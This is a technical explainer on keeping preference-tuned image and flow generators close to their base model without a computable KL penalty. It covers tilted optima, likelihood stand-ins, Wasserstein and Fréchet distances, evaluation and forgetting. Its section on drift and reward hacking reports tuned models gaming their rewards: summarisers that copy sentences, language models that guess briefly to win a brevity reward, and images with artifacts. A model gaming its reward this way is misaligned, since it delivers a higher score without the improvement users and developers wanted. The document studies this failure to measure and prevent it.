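# Keeping a preference-tuned model close to its base model without KL divergence

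## What the KL penalty does, and which models cannot compute it

In preference tuning, developers further train a generative model that already produces plausible text or images so that its outputs score higher on a reward, which is a function that gives each output a number. The reward can be as simple as the size of the compressed image file, or it can be a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The base model is the model before this stage, and developers usually keep a frozen copy of it. The tuned model is the one that training changes.

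No reward covers everything that made the base model useful. A learned reward also has errors, and long training against it tends to move the model towards outputs it scores too highly. Most recipes therefore add an anchor, a term in the training loss that pulls the tuned model towards a reference model, typically the base model. The standard anchor is the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities over samples from one of them.

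The KL penalty came to image generators from language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to tune GPT-2, partly because it favours variety and keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward is valid. In their style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, applied the penalty to text-to-image diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, then posed the same problem for one-step generators, which turn random noise into a finished image in a single pass. Most work on one-step generators dates from 2025 and 2026.

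### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let q(x) be the base model's probability of producing output x, p(x) the tuned model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p, q), with KL(p, q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)],

where E_p is the average over outputs drawn from the tuned model. The number β sets the strength of the pull. Papers differ on where they put it: Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, multiply the reward by β, so a large β in their tables means a weak pull.

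The best possible p has a closed form. Divide J by β and write the reward as a logarithm, using r/β = log exp(r/β):

J(p)/β = −E_p[log p(x) − log(q(x) · exp(r(x)/β))].

The product q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) does not sum to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

T(x) = q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting T back into the objective gives J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p, T). Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore p = T, the tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on the same formula and point out that Z is expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible output. Training on J directly does not require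 estimating Z.

Take a made-up model that answers the prompt "a bird" with one of three pictures, and a reward that gives a point for parrots:

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Crow | 0.30 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Parrot | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the parrot's weight is 0.10 × e ≈ 0.27, the three weights add up to Z ≈ 1.17, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.07. At β = 0.25, the parrot's weight is 0.10 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, Z is about 6.36, and the divergence is 1.58. In both columns, sparrows remain twice as common as crows. How much the tilt changes the odds between two outputs depends only on the difference in their rewards, so equally rewarded outputs keep their base odds. An output that the base model never produces still has zero probability after the tilt.

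Suppose a training run raises the probability of parrots to 0.23 but lowers that of crows to 0, with sparrows at 0.77. The average reward is the same as in the β = 1 column, but the KL divergence is five times as large, at 0.38. J therefore drops from 0.16 to −0.15, below the base model's 0.10. A substitute for the KL penalty should also respond to the loss of crows, but it is not obvious that a given substitute will.

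### Which models lack the likelihood

The reward term of J can be estimated without probabilities, by averaging the scores of sampled outputs. Estimating the KL term also requires log p(x) and log q(x), the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to each sampled output x.

Language models can compute log-likelihoods with almost no extra computation, because they give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the tuned model's log-probability minus the reference model's is multiplied by β and subtracted from the reward at each token. The reward model's score is added only at the end of the text.

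A one-step generator has nothing comparable. It is only a function G that maps a noise vector z to an image x = G(z). The probability of an image depends on which noise vectors lead to it and on how strongly G stretches or squeezes the space around them. If G is invertible, the change-of-variables formula expresses the stretching as the determinant of G's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value. For a 512 × 512 colour image, that matrix has about 786,000 rows and as many columns. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) write that such determinants are often intractable or require too much computation for high-dimensional data, and conclude that the KL term cannot be used unchanged for these models. Luo adds that researchers generally take images to lie on a low-dimensional surface inside pixel space, where even the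 gradient of the log-density is hard to approximate.

When a reward has no usable gradient, as with file size, the standard way to raise it is to weight the gradient of log p(x) by the reward, which also requires the tuned model's likelihood. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) lists what standard tuning methods rely on and one-step sampling lacks: denoising trajectories, scores at each noise level, sampler likelihoods and log-probabilities. One workaround is to freeze G and tune only its input noise, which Eyring and colleagues do with a small network that shifts the noise. If the shift varies gently enough from one noise vector to the next, the KL divergence in noise space is close to half the shift's average squared length, and it is at least as large as the divergence between the resulting images.

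Flow models are a less clear-cut case, because their likelihood exists and costs too much. A flow model learns a velocity field v(x, t), a function that gives the direction and speed at which a noisy sample x should move at time t. Generation starts from noise at t = 0 and follows dx/dt = v(x, t) until t = 1. Density changes along the way: where the field spreads neighbouring points apart, probability thins out. The rate of spreading is the divergence of the field, written div v, and the log-likelihood of the final image is

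log p(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt,

where p₀ is the density of the starting noise. In one dimension, a field that doubles every distance between t = 0 and t = 1 has an integrated divergence of log 2, and the density halves.

Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, put the number of network evaluations needed for an accurate integral at 100 to 1,000 per image. With ten or fewer, the answers are badly wrong. The divergence inside the integral is also hard to compute, since the work of computing it exactly, or the variance of a random estimate, grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, cite this computational burden as their reason for giving up the KL penalty in flow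 models.

Speeding up the sampler does not by itself make likelihoods easier to compute. Few-step models learn to jump along the sampling path, and Ai and colleagues observe that most of them lose the ability to compute likelihoods, while the rest still have to integrate over the whole path. Their own method adds a second output to the network and trains it to predict the accumulated divergence over each jump, so that a few evaluations return both an image and its log-likelihood. They demonstrated it on small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, and *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) introduces a more scalable training objective for the same kind of model. Fast generators therefore lack likelihoods partly because of how developers train them, usually without this extra output.

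### What diffusion samplers offer instead

Diffusion models do not give the likelihood of a finished image either, but they come with two stand-ins.

One way to apply a KL penalty to a diffusion model is to compute it over the individual sampling steps. A stochastic diffusion sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step, so the probability of going from one noisy image to the next has a simple formula. When both models use the same noise variance σ², the KL divergence between their steps is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by 2σ². Fan, Watkins and colleagues proved that the sum of these per-step divergences is an upper bound on the divergence between the final images, and they trained with that sum as the penalty, dropping one term of its exact gradient for efficiency. The bound can be loose because many paths lead to the same image. As Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026)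 point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, a penalty on the sampling dynamics discourages changes to the path even when the distribution of final images stays the same.

The per-step formula also depends on the added noise. Without noise, σ² is zero, each step has only one possible outcome, and the formula no longer works. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the approach does not carry over naturally to deterministic flow and few-step samplers. Developers can add noise to such a sampler, but then they are tuning a different sampling process from the one they pretrained.

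The other stand-in is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. To estimate it, one adds a random amount of noise to the finished image, has the model predict the velocity at that point, and measures the squared error. When this error is averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, a smaller average corresponds to a higher likelihood. The method needs only the final image and works with any sampler. *SHIFT* (2026) names two approximations in it: the bound replaces the likelihood, and uniform weights replace the correct weights over time.

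*DiPOD* (2026) writes the log-likelihood as the ELBO, a lower bound, plus a gap that is never negative. A KL penalty depends on the difference between the tuned and base models' log-likelihoods, but the difference between their ELBOs is not a bound on that difference. If tuning changes the gap, the estimate can err in either direction. According to *GDSD* (2026), this bias can make training collapse in diffusion language models.

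However, there is good evidence that the ELBO works for raising rewards. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and found that the choice of likelihood estimate mattered most. With the ELBO, its method raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects, counts and colours in the prompt, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. This was 4.6 times as efficient as a method built on per-step probabilities. But these results are about optimisation, and an estimate that produces useful updates can still be a poor measure of how far the model has moved.

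### Distance without probabilities

The Wasserstein-2 distance, W2, avoids likelihoods altogether. It is the root mean squared distance that samples must move, under the cheapest pairing, to turn one distribution into another. In symbols,

W2(p, q)² = min over pairings of E‖x − y‖²,

where x comes from p and y from q. Suppose the base model produces the values 0 and 10 equally often and the tuned model produces 1 and 12. Pairing 0 with 1 and 10 with 12 gives squared moves of 1 and 4, a mean of 2.5, and W2 = √2.5 ≈ 1.58. The other pairing, 0 with 12 and 10 with 1, has a mean of 112.5 and loses. The KL divergence between the same two models is infinite, because the tuned model produces values to which the base model gives no probability.

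W2 is therefore defined in cases where KL is useless, but it measures something different. In the bird example, suppose the sparrow and crow pictures are 1 unit apart and the parrot is 10 units from both. The W2 distance from the base model is then 3.63 for the tilted distribution at β = 1 and 3.66 for the version that lost its crows. The KL divergences for these two outcomes differed by a factor of five, but the W2 distances are nearly equal because moving probability from crows to nearby sparrows adds little to W2. How much variety a W2 anchor protects depends on the space in which the distances are measured.

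### Drift and reward hacking

Drift and reward hacking are different failures that often share a name. Drift is change in what the model generates, relative to the base model, that the reward did not call for. Reward hacking is a rise in the reward score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Eyring and colleagues, like many in the field, include moving far from the desired distribution in their description of reward hacking. The two failures often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

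The lost crow is an example of drift without reward hacking, because losing it did not falsely raise the reward. A more extreme case comes from an experiment by Hwang and colleagues on a one-step generator of CIFAR-10 images, where the reward favoured images that compress badly. One of their baselines, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on samples weighted by their reward. It moved the model very far without raising the reward. The FID, a distance between sets of images based on the mean and covariance of their features, rose from 2.90 to 162.1, while the reward fell from 1.30 to 0.92.

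Hacking can occur without drift. Suppose the bird reward was meant to measure how well a picture is drawn but actually responds to bright colours. The tuned model at β = 1 is exactly the tilted distribution, so it has no drift. Its average score has still more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.23, and the drawing is no better. Even a perfect KL penalty does not prevent this, because the error is in the reward and the base model could already produce the high-scoring pictures. Ziegler and colleagues probably saw a real case. Their summarisation models, tuned with the KL penalty on, became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had learned to satisfy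 that shortcut.

Evaluating outputs with a separate judge can reveal reward hacking that the training reward does not detect. Jiang and colleagues compared their method on the one-step generator SDXL-Turbo with DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient directly. The training reward was PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. DRaFT raised it from 22.45 to 24.45, while their method reached 23.66. But DRaFT's images tended to show visible artifacts, and a separate vision-language model, shown pairs of images for the same prompt, preferred those from Jiang and colleagues' method. An anchor limits drift from the base model, so it limits hacking only to the extent that the exploitable outputs are far from the base model by the anchor's own measure of distance.

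### Four families of anchor

Researchers now use four families of anchors in place of a computed KL divergence. Velocity-field anchors penalise the squared difference between the tuned and base models' velocities at the same noisy points. Fan, Shen and colleagues proved that, under a smoothness condition, this quantity also bounds the W2 distance between the models' outputs. Feature-space and kernel anchors compare batches of finished samples from the two models, either through a feature map (a fixed network that turns an image into a vector) or through pairwise similarities. Wasserstein proximal steps improve the objective a little at a time and penalise the W2 distance between each new version of the model and the previous one. Distillation anchors train the tuned model to reproduce the predictions of a frozen teacher, often the diffusion model from which developers made the one-step generator.

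## Before training: deciding what must stay the same and how to measure it

Developers can judge an anchor only if they decide before tuning what it should preserve, because afterwards they can nearly always find some measurement on which the tuned model looks unharmed. Before tuning, they should also choose a fixed set of prompts and random seeds (a seed determines the noise from which an image starts). They can use these to record a large set of the base model's samples, the variety among its images for a single prompt, its scores on tasks outside the reward, and how often it produces any rare output that matters, such as an unsafe image.

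### Distance from the base model's samples

The usual distance between two sets of images is the Fréchet distance. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the images' feature vectors under the tuned model p with those under the base model q:

FD(p, q) = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σ_p Σ_q^½)^½).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared difference measures how far the average has moved, and the trace term measures how much the spread has changed. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)². FID is the Fréchet distance computed on features from Inception-v3, an image classifier.

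The Fréchet distance, when computed from means and covariances, can be zero even if two distributions are very different. For example, it is zero if a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability under the base model and follows a standard normal distribution under the tuned model.

Papers also use the name FID both for comparisons with real images and for comparisons with the base model's own samples. The first measures realism, relative to whichever photographs the researchers picked, and the second measures drift. A model can move far from its base without changing its FID to real images. Suppose one feature averages 0 in real photographs and 0.5 in the base model's images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A tuned model that averages −0.5, with the same spread, has an FID to real images of 0.25, the same as the base model's, but its FID to the base model's samples is 1.

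To measure this, Passaro and colleagues compare 64 images from the tuned model with 64 from the base model for each prompt, using both Inception-v3 and DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. Comparing prompt by prompt matters because a model that drew dogs for "a cat" and cats for "a dog" could look unchanged if all its images were pooled.

A batch of 64 images is a small sample for FID. Inception-v3's usual feature vector has 2,048 entries, but 64 images can vary in at most 63 directions, so even two batches from the base model would have a nonzero FID. The models that Passaro and colleagues tuned on GenEval all have FIDs above 110, which are hard to interpret alone. Developers should compute the FID between two batches from the base model, using the same prompts and batch size, and compare every later FID with it.

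### What each distance responds to

Tuning can teach a model to produce something new, and distances differ greatly in how they treat this. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several rewards at once, and the models settled on outputs that the base model almost never produces. For instance, with an added reward for brevity, models stopped solving maths problems and only guessed, in about nine tokens. The researchers call this inventing a mode, where a mode is a cluster of similar outputs.

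In a one-dimensional example, the base model is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The tuned model draws from that same distribution 95% of the time and from N(6, 1) the other 5%.

- **KL(base, tuned) ≈ 0.05.** This divergence averages over the base model's samples, which almost never land near 6. Where they do land, the tuned model's density is 0.95 times the base model's, and −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05.
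- **KL(tuned, base) ≈ 0.70.** Now 5% of the samples come from the new mode, where the log-ratio averages 18 + log 0.05 ≈ 15. They contribute 0.75, and the remaining samples contribute about −0.05.
- **Squared W2 ≤ 1.8.** Carrying 5% of the probability a distance of 6 costs 0.05 × 36 = 1.8. The cheapest pairing sends the base model's largest values to the new mode, which lowers the cost to about 0.8.
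- **Fréchet distance ≈ 0.51.** With the value itself as the feature, the tuned mean is 0.3 and the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, for a standard deviation of 1.65. The distance is 0.3² + 0.65² ≈ 0.51.

The same calculations for three other changes show where each distance is weak:

| Change | KL(base, tuned) | KL(tuned, base) | Squared W2 | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mode, 5% of outputs, 6 away | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
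| New mode, 5% of outputs, 12 away | 0.05 | 3.40 | 5.0 | 3.60 |
| New mode, 0.1% of outputs, 6 away | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Loss of one of two equal modes, 6 apart | 8.31 | 0.69 | 14 | 13.7 |

KL(base, tuned) stays at 0.05 however far away the new mode lies, while KL(tuned, base), the direction used in the standard penalty, grows with the square of the distance. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the tuned model is a mixture that keeps a share 1 − ε of the base distribution, KL(base, tuned) is at most −log(1 − ε), wherever the remaining probability lies.

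The two directions of KL behave the opposite way when the tuned model loses a mode. If it drops half of the base distribution and keeps the other half intact, KL(tuned, base) is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, however different the lost half was from the rest. If it drops a mode that held 5% of the outputs, KL(tuned, base) is only 0.05. The standard penalty therefore penalizes lost variety fairly weakly, and a substitute that imitated it well would do the same. Li and colleagues suggest tracking KL(base, tuned) to detect forgetting and KL(tuned, base) to detect invention.

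The pattern also appears in real models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 300 steps on brevity alone and, separately, on correctness alone. Per token, KL(base, tuned) was 0.15 for the brevity model and 0.68 for the correctness model, so the brevity model, which had learned the shortcut, was closer to the base model by this measure. By KL(tuned, base), the brevity model was farther away, at 4.18 compared with 1.01 for the correctness model.

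An ordinary shift in the tuned distribution can also make a new mode harder to detect. If the main 95% of the tuned distribution in the example shifts by 1, the new mode raises KL(tuned, base) by 143% but KL(base, tuned) by only 11%.

Developers cannot compute either divergence for a generator without likelihoods. They can estimate the Fréchet distance and W2 from samples, and in the table both respond to added and lost modes, though only as far as the feature map separates them. The Fréchet distance is especially weak at detecting rare outputs, because for small shares it falls with the square of the share. When the new mode becomes 50 times rarer, the distance becomes more than a thousand times smaller, and sampling noise would hide it. Developers who care about a rare output have to look for it directly, using a detector, prompts likely to trigger it, and far more samples than they need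 to estimate a distance.

### Variety among images for one prompt

DreamSim is a perceptual distance that its developers trained to agree with people about how similar two images look. Let z(x) be an image's DreamSim feature vector, scaled to length 1. DreamSim diversity is the average dissimilarity of two independent samples x and x′ for the same prompt:

Div(p) = E[1 − z(x)·z(x′)] = 1 − ‖E[z(x)]‖².

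It is 0 if every seed gives the same picture. The second form is convenient because it needs only the average vector.

In the bird example, diversity separates two outcomes that W2 hardly distinguished. If the sparrow, crow and parrot pictures have feature vectors at right angles to one another, diversity is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.54 for the base model, 0.62 for the tilted distribution at β = 1, and 0.35 for the model that reached the same reward but lost its crows.

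The tilted distribution at β = 0.25 has a diversity of just 0.25, although it is the exact optimum and has not drifted. Most of its samples are parrots because parrots get a higher reward. So lower diversity is evidence of drift only relative to other models with the same reward.

DreamSim diversity also doesn't compare the tuned model with the base model, so a tuned model that replaced varied birds with equally varied cars would keep its score. Mistakes count as variety too, so a model's score can fall simply because it makes fewer of them.

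Scores for single images cannot replace this measurement. A model that repeats one excellent picture for all 64 seeds may well have a higher average score than a model that draws 64 different ones. A better judge of individual images would not help, since the repetition is visible only when someone compares images with each other. Passaro and colleagues report PickScore and ImageReward, another learned measure of preference, but for this reason do not use them as evidence about reward hacking.

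*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had tuned on the GenEval reward with Flow-GRPO. In this reinforcement learning method, the model learns from rewards on its own outputs, normally with a KL penalty over the sampling steps. Under a strict form of GenEval scoring, the base model scored 0.51, the version with the penalty 0.91 and a version without it 0.92. The penalty barely changed the score, but every image from the version without it had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions.

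The penalty did not preserve all the variety either. Zhang and Liu found that the average DINOv2 distance between eight images for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after tuning. Part of that fall reflects fewer failures. The largest drop, from 0.39 to 0.22, was on prompts about spatial relations, where the model had learned to place objects correctly but in much the same layout each time.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

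Longer training usually raises both the reward and the distance from the base model, so a method that learns slowly will tend to look well anchored at the end of a fixed training budget. Suppose method A finishes with a reward of 0.9 and an FID to the base model of 40, while method B finishes with a reward of 0.7 and an FID of 20. If A's FID was only 12 when its reward passed 0.7, then A stayed closer to the base model than B at the same reward, even though A's final FID is higher.

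A matched-reward comparison avoids this by comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) that have reached the same reward. It also helps separate drift from the change needed to reach that reward. In the bird example, two models had an average reward of 0.23, with KL divergences of 0.07 and 0.38. A model needs a divergence of at least 0.07 to reach this reward, so the second model's extra 0.31 is drift. With real models nobody knows the minimum, but comparing two methods at equal reward still shows which one moved further than necessary.

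Passaro and colleagues set out a usable protocol. They train each configuration with three seeds and evaluate the first checkpoint that reaches a chosen reward. A configuration counts as reaching that reward only if all three seeds do. Two configurations tie unless their means differ by more than the larger of their standard deviations. If a method used a feature network in training, they do not credit it for doing well on measurements from that network or a closely related one. This rule matters for anyone who trains with a feature-space anchor, because the distance used in training is the one most likely to look good.

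Plotting each checkpoint's reward against its FID to the base model extends the comparison to the whole run. The better method has the lower FID at a given reward. The plot also shows two problems with a single threshold: a run can overshoot it between checkpoints, and a strongly anchored run may never reach it.

Comparing models at equal reward changes how some published results should be interpreted. In the SDXL-Turbo comparison by Jiang and colleagues, DRaFT also ended with the higher training reward, so some of its visible artifacts may have come from further optimization rather than a difference between the methods. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example in language models. Lowering the learning rate in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well than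 it did at the higher rate, even after more passes through the data.

Matching cannot correct a faulty reward, so a separate judge is still necessary.

### Skills the reward does not cover

Developers cannot tell from a distance in feature space which abilities have changed. They have to run tests to find out, and their choice of tests largely determines what they find.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) tuned image models on a single reward, either PickScore or GenEval, and then scored them on two benchmarks not used in training. On DPG-Bench, which tests how faithfully images follow detailed prompts, scores stayed close to the base model's, rising slightly after tuning on PickScore and falling slightly after tuning on GenEval. The GenEval-tuned model improved on T2I-CompBench++, but the paper points out that some of that benchmark's categories resemble the GenEval training prompts. The improvement is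 therefore evidence of transfer to similar prompts, but provides little evidence about whether unrelated skills survived.

Zhang and Liu measured the success rate on each of 553 prompts that were absent from training, using 32 seeds per prompt. The rate fell by more than 0.1 from the base model's on only one prompt with the KL penalty, but on ten without it. For "A white sandwich", the rate was 0.28 in the base model, 0.03 after tuning without the penalty, and 0.84 after tuning with it. The averages for the two tuned models, 0.91 and 0.92, did not reveal this difference. However, these prompts test the same kinds of skill as the reward, so the result does not show what happened to the model's other abilities.

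The share of prompts the model solves at least once in 32 tries is also useful to record, because a tuned model could succeed more often on average while losing the ability to solve some prompts. Here, that share rose from 0.92 to 0.99 with the penalty.

One of their prompts, "a purple bear", shows that developers must also decide which of the base model's habits are worth keeping. The base model draws a toy, which GenEval's detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The version trained with the KL penalty still draws the toy, while the version trained without it draws an animal and always passes. A reader of the prompt might accept either picture, so developers have to judge whether the penalty preserved a reasonable interpretation or an error.

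An average over a suite of benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images, on one domain at a time. Scores on CountBenchQA, which asks models to count objects, fell by up to 67% relative to the base model. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, and the average over the suite stayed about level.

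Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a worst-k curve instead. For every k from one to the number of benchmarks, the curve shows the average of the k worst relative changes from the base model. If five benchmarks change by −60%, −5%, +10%, +20% and +35%, the ordinary average is zero, but the curve is −60% at k = 1 and −32.5% at k = 2. With many noisy benchmarks, the worst measured change will be negative even if the model hasn't changed, so the curve needs a baseline from repeated evaluations of the base model.

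### Does distance predict lost abilities?

If distance from the base model reliably predicted forgetting, developers could watch one number and run fewer tests. The best-known evidence that it does is *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained a small network on two tasks, sorting digits into odd and even and recognising clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for an even image, so models can reach the same accuracy at very different distances from the base model.

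KL(base, tuned), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. R² was 0.93 for KL(tuned, base) and 0.80 for total variation, another distance between output probabilities. It was only 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations and 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in its weights. A distance that is easy to compute may therefore predict forgetting much less accurately than KL.

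Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which fully correct labels would keep the network closest to the base model in KL. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only for the toy task. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the R² dropped to 0.71, which they attribute to noise in the estimates.

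Chen and colleagues later found a looser link. Across their models, tasks and training methods, KL(base, tuned) had a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop on other tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's current outputs.

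*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models. The theory in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that KL and forgetting are linked, so it adds no independent support for the link.

Much of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring the distance on different prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's own data bounds the loss on that task. Staying close to the base model on the new task's prompts protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough, because a model can match the base model on every training prompt and still behave differently on others.

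The experiments by Kumar and colleagues fit this explanation. Every comparison method, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Their own method penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, and its worst loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across nine combinations of domain and model size. According to their theory, random inputs can protect skills unrelated to the new task, but protecting skills close to it requires relevant examples.

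None of these tests used an image generator, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the link holds for other kinds of generative model. For an image generator, a small distance on the training prompts is not enough to show that the model kept its other abilities. Developers should also measure distance on a separate, broad set of prompts, and treat a rise on either set as a reason to run the skill tests early.

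## Matching the frozen model's velocity field

The velocity-field anchor is the most common substitute for the KL penalty in flow and diffusion models. It adds this term to the training loss:

α · E‖v_tuned(x, t) − v_base(x, t)‖².

Here x is a noisy sample, t is its time, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each evaluation requires one extra pass through the frozen network but no likelihood computation. One-step generators have no velocity field, so they cannot use the penalty in this form.

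### One training step

ORW-CFM-W2, the method of Fan, Shen and colleagues, combines the penalty with reward-weighted training on the model's own images. One step goes as follows:

1. The tuned model turns noise into a finished image x₁, and the reward function scores it.
2. The score becomes a weight, w = exp(τ · r(x₁)), where τ controls how strongly training favours high rewards.
3. The training code draws a random time t and fresh noise ε, and mixes the noise into the image: x = (1 − t)ε + t·x₁. The velocity that leads straight from this noise to this image is u = x₁ − ε.
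4. Both networks predict a velocity at (x, t). The loss is w‖v_tuned − u‖² + α‖v_tuned − v_base‖², and its gradient updates only the tuned model.

For a single sample, the loss is smallest when the tuned velocity equals the weighted average (w·u + α·v_base)/(w + α). Suppose that in one coordinate u is 3, the base velocity is 1, and α and τ are both 1. For an image with reward 0, w = 1 and the loss is smallest at a tuned velocity of 2. For an image with reward 2, w ≈ 7.4 and the loss is smallest at 2.76. The anchor's effective strength therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value of α that works for one reward function may be far too weak for another.

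Passaro and colleagues show that several later methods for tuning flow models reduce to a reward-weighted regression plus a squared velocity anchor. Some papers justify the anchor by treating it as a KL divergence, and others by treating it as a Wasserstein distance.

### The penalty as a KL divergence between paths

The KL interpretation needs a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step, so that the per-step formula for diffusion samplers applies. Let the noise have variance σ² per unit of time, and let Δ be the difference between the two models' drifts, where the drift is the non-random part of the motion. Over a short step dt, the predicted means differ by Δ·dt and the noise has variance σ²dt, so the step contributes ‖Δ‖²dt/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole sampling paths:

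KL(tuned paths, base paths) = E ∫₀¹ ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) dt,

where the average runs over the tuned model's paths. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) derives the same formula in continuous time from Girsanov's theorem, which compares random processes that share their noise but differ in drift.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, express this in terms of velocities. They consider a family of samplers with a noise setting η. At η = 0 the sampler is the deterministic flow, and at η = 1 it reverses the process of gradually adding noise to images. With t running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, their result is

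KL(tuned paths, base paths) = E ∫₀¹ [(1 + η)²/(4η)] · [t/(1 − t)] · ‖v_tuned − v_base‖² dt.

The factor t/(1 − t) is 0.11 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 99 at t = 0.99, so the path divergence penalizes a late change in velocity far more than an early one. ORW-CFM-W2 draws t uniformly and weights all times equally, so its penalty is not a path divergence. Equal weights are easier to train with because the exact weight grows without limit near the finished image. Xu and colleagues recommend weights that keep the penalty bounded at all times, although the penalty then no longer exactly equals the KL divergence.

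The other factor, (1 + η)²/(4η), depends only on the sampler. It is 1 at η = 1, about 3 at η = 0.1, 25.5 at η = 0.01 and infinite at η = 0. If a model's velocity field is accurate, all these samplers produce the same distribution of images from it. Lowering η from 1 to 0.01 can therefore increase the path divergence between two models about 25-fold without changing the distribution of images either model generates.

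The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Minimum-Excess-Work Guidance* (2025) uses to prove the upper bound on the divergence between final images, shows what the gap consists of:

KL(paths) = KL(outputs) + average KL(paths that end at a given output).

The last term is never negative. It is zero if, for every finished image, both models have the same distribution over the sequences of noisy images that lead to it. At η = 1 this holds when each sampler exactly reverses the noising of its own images, and the time-weighted penalty then equals the KL divergence between outputs.

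*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes another drawback, the initial value function bias. Tuning cannot change how often each starting noise occurs. If the starting noise partly determines the image, the best model under a path penalty no longer produces the tilted distribution. In the bird example at β = 0.25, the tilted distribution contains 86% parrots. Suppose half of the starting noises lead to a parrot 20% of the time and the other half never do. The path penalty then tilts each half separately, so parrots rise to 93% in the first half and stay at zero in the second, for 47% overall. The bias disappears at η = 1, because the starting noise then carries no information about the final image.

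### The penalty as a bound on W2

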